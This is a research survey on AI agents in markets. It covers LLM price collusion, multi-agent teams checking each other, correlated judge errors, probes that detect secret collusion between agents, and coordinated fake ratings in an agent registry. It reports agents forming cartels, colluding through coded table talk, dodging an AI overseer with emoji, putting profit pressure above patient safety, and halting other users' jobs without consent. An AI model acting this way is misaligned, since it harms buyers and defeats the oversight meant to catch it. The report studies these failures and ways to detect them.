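Douglas and colleagues prove that two symmetric programs without randomness always end up at the high price, but that two programs that keep experimenting at random never do so in the long run, because their choices stop matching and they learn to undercut each other for higher profit. If the random experimentation fades over time, the outcome depends partly on chance. Small differences between the programs, such as random tie-breaking, may not be enough to prevent high prices.

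Q-learning programs, which do see their rivals' prices, can get stuck in a similar way. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) considers programs that happen to charge the same high price throughout their experimental phase. Since none of them has tried undercutting, they never learn that it would be profitable, and they stay at the high price. The paper calculates a minimum probability for this outcome. Programs can get stuck at the competitive price for the same reason. The paper also identifies tables of estimates that would lead programs to punish price cuts, so Q-learning can produce either kind of collusion.

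There is good evidence of punishment in the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined closely. Random experimentation alone had tested each cell about 20 times on average, and the forced price cuts were unprofitable. In about half of the sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. In the rest, the possible gain was usually small. But critics question how often this happens elsewhere. Bichler and colleagues report that Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learning programs that experimented enough. They also say there is little evidence that businesses commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

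Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested several bandit programs that they consider more realistic. They also proved that one large class of programs, which almost always avoid actions with clearly worse average results, reaches competitive or near-competitive prices in standard pricing games. In their simulations, prices stayed high only if there were few sellers and all of them used the same version of Q-learning or of a bandit method called UCB. When sellers used different programs, prices soon became competitive.

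Most of these studies assume that the same prices always produce the same sales. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) let demand vary at random and study sellers that ignore their rivals' prices. If the sellers reduce their experimentation too quickly, prices may settle almost anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels. If they keep experimenting, prices become competitive. They also find that a seller that takes its rivals' prices into account earns more than one that doesn't, so owners who can choose their software have a reason to abandon the design that causes spurious collusion.

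The dispute matters for anyone who wants to ban such behaviour. A ban on algorithms that punish rivals for cutting prices would cover the programs that Calvano and colleagues tested, but not two bandit algorithms that don't observe each other's prices. Some economists have proposed forbidding algorithms that respond to competitors' prices, but this rule would also miss the bandits, because they don't use those prices as an input.

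### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, because they have already been trained on a great deal of writing about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each round, an agent received its costs, its notes from the previous round, and the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit but did not reveal how demand worked or that a computer program was running the other shop.

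The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. In one, they added that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds and took the results from the last 50 rounds of each run.

Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but considerably higher under the one that stressed profitability. Total profits in the profitability runs were close to what a common owner would have earned, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. Yet when asked, the agents in those runs consistently answered, correctly, that lower prices increase sales. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. If prices changed every ten minutes, 300 rounds would take about two days.

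Fish and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the agents' notes. They took sentences from the notes, inserted them into an agent's notes early in a run, and restarted the run from that point. One such sentence warned against drastic price cuts that might start a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had originally. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, both up and down, and these responses faded over several rounds, much as in a reward-punishment scheme.

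This experiment shows that worrying about price wars can raise prices, but not that it caused most of the increase. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although the agents may have expressed the same worry in other words.

The main results also held with the newer model GPT-5.2, when demand varied randomly, and when the agents differed from each other. In another experiment, published in the journal Stanford Computational Antitrust, language models kept prices above the competitive level without being instructed to.

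Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and bidders benefit if everyone bids low. Auction bidding is closer to what purchasing agents do. If several competing manufacturers used such agents to bid for the same steel, the mill might receive less than if the agents competed fully.

Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, agents in a simulated market had the sole goal of maximising their profit over the whole session, and they had an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer repeatedly used it to form cartels and set minimum prices. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. A marketplace could catch this collusion by reading the messages, but the agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues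 left none.

### How much the agents have to resemble each other

Competing businesses may use different models, give them different instructions and have different data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these differences matter. Most of its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, while short-sighted ones prioritised immediate profit.

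| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---:|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
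| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |

These percentages describe prices, so they aren't comparable with D, which describes profits. Three agents may have had a larger increase than two partly because the largest increase that benefits sellers can grow with the number of sellers. In the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, going from two sellers to four lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05, so the rise from the competitive price to the monopoly price grows from 31% to 54%. In a similar market, a 36% rise among three sellers wouldn't necessarily mean that they coordinated better than two. Keppo and colleagues also found that three agents took longer to settle on a high price, and that five did not sustain one.

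Language models paired with Q-learning programs failed to sustain high prices within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues argue that a Q-learning program can't interpret the steady prices a language model uses to signal cooperation. Two language models of different sizes reached almost the same final price as two of equal size, but took longer to get there. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed.

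Different language models can also collude with each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning off or at a minimum. D was 79% when all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, 72% with Google's Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT gained nothing, but only because their prices kept drifting above the monopoly level, where too many customers stopped buying.

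Mixing the models did not reduce collusion overall. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from their members' single-model markets, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them high. Markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected, because Claude started lower and followed its rivals down. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop prices from settling. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found about as much collusion in pairs of models from different developers as in pairs of the same model, in an experiment where the models chose quantities instead of prices.

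How much similarity matters therefore depends on the kind of program. Two bandits coordinate because they experiment in sync, and a difference in learning rule can be enough to disrupt this. A language model already has pricing tendencies before it enters the market, and models from different developers may have similar ones, just as they make many of the same mistakes. Two sellers' models could both have learned to avoid price wars without being trained together. That would explain why the choice of models matters more than whether they're identical, but neither Lee nor Keppo and colleagues have shown that this is the cause.

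### Changing the instructions or the incentives

Owners increasingly use one AI system to improve another's instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two competing agents the same strategic advice and had a language model rewrite it after each set of simulated markets. This model could see both agents' complete records but was instructed not to use the advice to pass on secret information.

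After three rewrites, prices were steadier, and each agent's profit was closer to what it would have been under a common owner. Total profit barely changed, so the rewrites mainly made coordination more stable and divided the profit more evenly. The advice included keeping a steady discount relative to the other seller and avoiding identical prices. It also worked in markets that the rewriting model had not seen.

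A software supplier might do something similar by accident if it served five competing shops and used all their sales records to improve the instructions it gave each of them. The shops would not need to exchange messages or share an owner, and the supplier might only want its customers to earn more. According to Wu and Zeevi, Cao and Hu also found that a shared AI model can produce prices above the competitive level.

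In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested ways to bring prices down. Garra first repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found a weaker effect. Under the instructions that stressed profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. Under the instructions that mentioned undercutting, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

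Warning the agents against collusion lowered their prices but left some above the competitive level. Reducing their profits by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level. Adding another seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level that Garra had calculated for a market with such a seller.

Other studies had mixed results on whether warnings work. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it but outside enforcement did. Even where a warning works, the owner controls the instructions and may gain from removing it. A marketplace can impose charges or admit new sellers without the owner's cooperation, although a seller that sets random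 prices would be easier to add to a simulation than to a real market.

### Coordination that an ownership register would miss

In all of these experiments, each agent worked for a separate shop, and a common owner existed only as a benchmark. The experiments show that agents can coordinate without a common owner, but they don't measure how much more agents would coordinate with one. A real common owner could just tell its agents to maximise their combined profit.

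Similarity between agents is probably a better warning sign of uninstructed collusion than shared ownership. The best evidence is that high prices disappeared when Bichler and colleagues mixed different learning programs, and that Keppo and colleagues' language models failed to sustain high prices alongside Q-learning programs. Lee's results are a reason not to treat language models from different developers as independent. A marketplace would learn more from the type of program, its instructions and its supplier than from the developer's name alone.

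Suppose five competing machinery dealers on the marketplace use pricing agents from one supplier. If the marketplace grouped agents only by owner, it would treat these as five unrelated actors and miss any coordination among them. For monitoring, it should be able to examine the five together. It could copy the agents into a simulated market, force one to cut its price and see how the others respond.

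The marketplace would still need to know who owns the agents, because a company may legally coordinate prices across its own branches. If two of the five dealers were branches of one company, high profits across those two wouldn't be evidence of wrongdoing. If the company claimed that its branches set prices independently, the same test could check whether their agents respond to each other, but it couldn't rule out that the company would coordinate them later.

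Monitoring the five dealers together doesn't mean that they should share a spending limit or pay each other's debts. Deciding which dealer to sanction is harder than monitoring them. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised prices the most but earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others charged slightly less and took its customers. Punishing only the seller that raised prices the most would have spared those that profited most. If the supplier's shared instructions caused the high prices, requiring a change to the instructions would make more sense than suspending one dealer.

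How urgent this is depends on the market. The simulated shops faced a handful of fixed competitors, never ran out of stock and sold one product each. Many online marketplaces have dozens of sellers for the same item, and in the study by Keppo and colleagues the price increase had almost disappeared with five sellers. A town with two petrol stations is closer to the simulations, and German stations with one local competitor raised their margins after both adopted pricing software. Specialised machinery may also have only two or three sellers, so a marketplace with limited resources could start its checks there.

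## Experiments on whether agents in a group check or follow one another

A company may want agent 8 to check the orders agent 3 prepares. This division of duties is the best reason to count co-owned agents separately for some purposes. When people divide duties this way, a second employee may spot a mistake the first missed, and a dishonest buyer would need an accomplice.

The safeguard works because the two employees have different experience and knowledge, and because the approver could lose their job for signing a false invoice. Agents 3 and 8 may run on the same model, and neither risks losing a job. Researchers have begun to measure how much protection remains when agents check each other, mostly in teams of agents that write software or share a budget.

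### Teams that leave the danger to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. In each team, a project manager divided a software task into eight parts and gave each part to a different programmer. All nine agents ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models.

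One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases, the fewest that would meet the safety goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss.

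The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more sepsis patients out of 28 than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

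Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only about four points higher once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model. Agents can also take their peers' actions as permission. In OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident, one agent cited what the others were doing as a reason to continue, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety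 Incidents*.

The researchers came closest to testing agent 8's job when they required a reviewer to approve each part before the programmer could finish it. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the project manager. None of these reliably made teams as safe as the single agent, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system. A group chat didn't reliably help either.

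It worked better to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. With both measures, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind. The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Only one model showed a clear gap between the team and the single agent on this task, and adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised that team's ethics score above the single agent's.

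The safety lead ran on the same model as its colleagues, so a useful check doesn't always require a second model. It seems to require an agent that is responsible for the whole result and can act on what it finds. If agent 8 only compares six $10,000 payments with the budget, it may approve all six without considering whether the company should buy a $60,000 machine. But the experiments always compared teams with a single agent on the same model, so they would miss any mistake that the model makes both alone and in a team.

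### One agent for everyone or one agent each

In that study, all the agents had the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. They compared three arrangements in 77 scenarios: a coordinator that served all the users, a team with one agent per user, and the same kind of team without messaging between agents. In every scenario, the users had to share something, such as a calendar or a budget.

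In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value each arrangement produced with two Anthropic models, as a share of the best achievable value.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

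Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

If a marketplace gives a company's 20 agents a shared spending limit of $100,000, they are in much the same position as the researchers' agents, and nothing ensures that the most important purchases come first. In the experiments, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when a lead agent was told to put valuable jobs first, but the largest teams still did poorly.

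Messages did not always help. In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment in a full calendar. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 81% of patients without messages and 70% with them. The agents without messages could still all read the same patient notes. Better instructions made a much larger difference. With rules such as booking the patient before ending the call, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

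The failure most relevant to approvals occurred when agents placed a single order for several people. One person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before paying in only 47–67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the block. A company could impose the same rule on agent 3, so that it can't pay while it has an unread objection from agent 8.

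Sharing a model doesn't make agents pursue a common plan. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing at first that the others existed. Paliskara and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents with incompatible goals readily start a turf war.

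Yet copies can also be too alike to work well together. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. The agents had just learned that A was working again. In all 24 runs of one version with Anthropic's Haiku model, every agent chose A. This was a sensible response to the news for each agent, but because all nine chose A, the group completed six jobs instead of eight.

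If the company's 20 agents all read that a supplier has cut its prices, they might likewise all order from it at once, even if they can't communicate and nobody told them to coordinate. A limit on the owner's total exposure to one supplier would cover this case, but a rule against communication between agents would not.

### Sellers with a channel, a boss and an overseer

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had a reason to collude. Five sellers and five buyers, each representing a different company, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In the basic version, all the sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could send each other one message per round.

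| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 |
| Sellers cannot send messages | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 |
| All sellers use GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $89.57–93.22 |
| All sellers use Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $86.33–90.97 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers | $89.37 | $87.82–90.97 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 |
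| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 |

When sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and their written plans showed more intention to coordinate. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain because the intervals with and without messages overlap. The sellers may not have gained from messaging, since high asking prices can reduce sales. Their total profit averaged $451 with messages and $613 without, though both figures varied a lot between sessions. The choice of model had a similarly modest effect on trade prices.

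The overseer was another AI agent, which read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters if it found collusion. Prices fell, although some sellers kept trying to signal with a single arrow or emoji. The boss's message warned sellers that the company would decommission them if they didn't maintain healthy profit margins. It had a much larger effect than the overseer, raising prices to about $96 whether or not there was one. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the pressure may also have made each seller reluctant to lower its price, independently of any collusion.

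These sellers worked for different companies, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about co-owned agents, but it suggests a weakness in approvals within one company. The owner of agents 3 and 8 can put the same pressure on both, for example by telling them an order must go through by Friday. Agent 8 might then approve an order it would otherwise have stopped. A human approver faces pressure too, but can refuse, resign or go to the authorities.

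### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Even when the owner is honest, one agent's approval of another's work adds little if the checker would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

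Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for an owner to find two good models that fail in different ways.

The pattern holds in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If these figures carry over to purchasing, a second employee would be a much more independent check than a second model.

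The formula for correlated recommendations shows how little information several such opinions may add. For approvals, the more useful number is how often both agents accept the same bad order. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the equivalent for false claims. If the two models wrongly accept a share p and a share q of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

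p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose agents 3 and 8 would each accept 10% of bad orders. If their errors were independent, 1% of bad orders would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, about 4.2% would. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 3.3%, but halving each agent's error rate at the original correlation would reduce it to 2.0%.

This example uses the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found for same-family and different-family pairs of models, with one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal states. Mixing families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, and raised it slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, with another. Buying agent 8's model from a different developer is therefore a weak safeguard unless that model is also good at the task.

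An owner can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask models to judge a statement and its opposite separately. If agent 8 accepts both "this order is within the budget" and "this order exceeds the budget", it must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one passes this test.

A large panel of checkers isn't a complete solution either. In Kohli's study, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a lone objection can be valuable. A company could send an order to a person whenever any checker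 objects, if it can tolerate the false alarms.

Language models may also favour their own work. This self-preference is hard to measure, because a model's own answers may be better or the judge may be bad at difficult questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only the extra chance that a judge prefers its own inferior answer to a similarly inferior one from another model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that adjusted for quality and still found a preference for models of the same family.

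How work is labelled may matter as much as who produced it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer. When judges didn't know who had made a selection, their preference for their own selections disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, regardless of who had really made it. The company can therefore remove one source of bias by not telling agent 8 where an order came from. Hiding the source won't stop a judge from counting a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found this bias, which inflates the scores of models from the judge's own developer in particular.

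Approval by a co-owned agent is still useful inside the company. Agent 8 will catch some of agent 3's mistakes, and it will catch more if it is accurate, can see the whole purchase and can stop it. A seller should give the approval much less weight, because the seller has still heard from only one company.

### Looking for collusion inside the model

If two agents have secretly agreed to approve each other's orders, their messages may still look ordinary. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, look for evidence of collusion in the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. They use a probe, a simple classifier that learns which activation patterns accompany collusion.

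To train the probes, the researchers simulated committees of four agents that voted on decisions in areas such as medicine and finance. In some runs, the researchers told a few members to push the committee towards the worse option and let them plan in a private channel. A probe then gave every agent a score. The researchers combined these scores in several ways, such as taking the highest or subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

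They tested the probes on a different kind of collusion. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and told a partner when to bet more, using a code they had invented beforehand that sounded like innocent table talk. On each of four openly available models, the best method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding game gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

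Monitors that read only the conversation did far worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour. Even with a few examples, a Claude Sonnet monitor caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

But the probes transferred only partly to agents that had started to collude without instructions. They also require access to the model's activations, which a developer has for its own models and anyone has for an openly available model they run. A marketplace that sees only orders and ratings lacks this access, as does a company that rents a closed model.

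In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found a more basic problem with the original committee tests. Every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it, the published type of probe couldn't tell them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their own improved probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from what the agents had read.

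They then gave agents the same instruction and let each decide whether to follow it. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the activations contain some information about the decision itself. But when set to falsely flag 1% of honest groups, the probe caught only 45% of the attempts. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 groups of agents and 100 are colluding. The probe would flag 45 of those and about 1,000 honest groups. A flag might justify looking more closely at a group, but it would hardly justify suspending it.

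A probe that detects instructions could still help show whether agents that share an owner have received the same orders, such as to praise a new agent. Using the probe to decide sanctions would be unfair to the agents that refused.

Another, simpler reason to monitor co-owned agents together is that a harmful task can be split among them. Mohsin and Rahman cite evidence that such splitting can defeat checks that cover only one part of the task, unless the monitor can identify which agents belong together.

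### Owner, model and channel

These experiments vary different things, and it is easy to credit ownership with an effect that belongs to the model or the channel.

| Study | Owner or user | Model | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | One set of goals for the whole team | The same within each team | Varied |
| Paliskara and colleagues | One agent for all users or one for each | The same within each team | Varied |
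| Agrawal and colleagues | A different company for every agent | Varied | Varied |
| Kim and colleagues | None | Varied | None |
| Gorbett and colleagues | None | Varied | None |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of ownership. Paliskara and colleagues come closest, but replacing one coordinator with 16 agents changes the number of agents and how much each one knows, as well as whom each one serves. The coordinator may do better simply because it can see every request.

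A cleaner experiment would give agent 8 the same set of orders, some with deliberate errors, and change only whether they came from another of the company's agents or from a stranger's. Its model and instructions would stay fixed. If agent 8 missed more errors in its own company's orders, ownership itself would be affecting how well it checks. The results on self-labels make this plausible, though they concern the label "your own work" rather than "your company's work."

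The researchers would also have to test the owner's power to give orders, since a label can't reproduce it. They could send agents 3 and 8 the same message from a boss who wants the purchase to go through, and in other runs send it only to agent 3. The difference in how many bad purchases agent 8 approves would show how much its independence depends on the owner not pressuring it.

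## What has been observed in agent registries and markets

Experiments can show how agents behave under conditions a researcher has chosen, but not how many agents real owners run or how often those agents praise one another. Some of this is visible in systems already in use. A public registry of AI agents lets anyone inspect every registration and rating, and a security lapse at a social network for agents revealed how many owners its database listed. The best-known field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations.

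### How the ERC-8004 registry works

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together so that nobody can quietly alter past entries. It is meant to help agents from different companies decide whether to deal with each other without relying on one company to keep the records. It started on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

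To register an agent, an owner needs a wallet, which is an account that anyone can open by generating a secret key. The registry gives the agent a number and records which wallet holds it. The owner can add a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it, and can later transfer the agent to another wallet. The registry attaches ratings to the agent's number, so whoever buys an agent also gets the ratings it received under previous owners.

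Almost any wallet can rate any agent for a small transaction fee by submitting a number and up to two labels, such as "trust" or "response time". The reviewer doesn't have to be a registered agent or show that it has ever dealt with the agent it is rating. But the registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorised to operate the agent.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

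| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
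| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

### Who holds the agents

On Ethereum and Base, 1% of the wallets held more than half of the agents. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every wallet holds the same number of agents and close to 1 if a single wallet holds nearly all of them. It was 0.733 on Ethereum and 0.708 on Base, but only 0.133 on BNB Smart Chain.

Counting wallets can make ownership look more concentrated than it is. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Olas keeps 605 agents in one shared account, each linked to a separate service. Neither platform necessarily operates the agents it registered. If a marketplace treated every wallet as one owner, it could put hundreds of unrelated users under a single spending limit.

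Counting wallets can also hide concentration. Ownership looks most even on BNB Smart Chain, yet about half of the agents there have the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". The registry would look the same whether these agents belonged to thousands of people who each got one from the same platform or to a few people who each opened thousands of wallets.

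Most of the registered agents don't appear to be in use. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The owner of a wallet with 500 registered agents may therefore not be running any of them.

### Reviewers with the same source of money

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers that might be the same party by identifying the wallet that first sent each reviewer money. A new wallet is empty, so someone normally has to send it cryptocurrency before it can pay the fee for a rating. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also combined groups across blockchains when the same address was the first funder on both. They flagged the reviewers in these groups as coordinated.

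Some of the groups submitted ratings that are hard to explain as independent opinions. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder submitted 90 ratings of three agents, and about 89% of those ratings were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 reviewers submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. They submitted 6,295 of these within 24 hours. A buyer who saw dozens of ratings for an agent there might well have been seeing ratings from one party.

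But a shared funder does not prove a shared owner. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. A company may fund its employees' wallets, and a platform may give new users a few cents to get started. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because these often serve many unrelated users, but an exchange can also pay from an ordinary wallet. They do not estimate how many independent reviewers they flagged by mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe the groups more cautiously, as "candidate coordinated campaigns".

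The method can also miss coordination. An owner who knows about the method can fund each wallet from a different source. Excluding smart contracts also left out one of the clearest cases, in which one operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers found this case only by looking further into who had operated the contract.

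The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore more useful as a warning about the ratings than as a count of dishonest owners, whose true share could be higher or lower. If the flagged groups are even roughly right, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base have no independent ratings.

It is also unclear whether the groups were promoting anyone. Among agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers on Ethereum, flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by about 16 among those that listed a service, as one would expect if owners were praising agents they wanted people to hire. But flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by about nine points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base had also rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no description file, and there is little point in promoting an agent when nobody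 can find out how to use it. Some of these reviewers may have been automated rating services, or people trying to make the registry look busy.

An honest rating service that uses 80 wallets should still count as one reviewer, because its 80 ratings reflect one opinion. A marketplace can therefore group wallets when counting ratings, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Suspending the same wallets would require much better evidence, since some of them may have nothing in common except the exchange they used.

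### Why a ban on self-rating isn't enough

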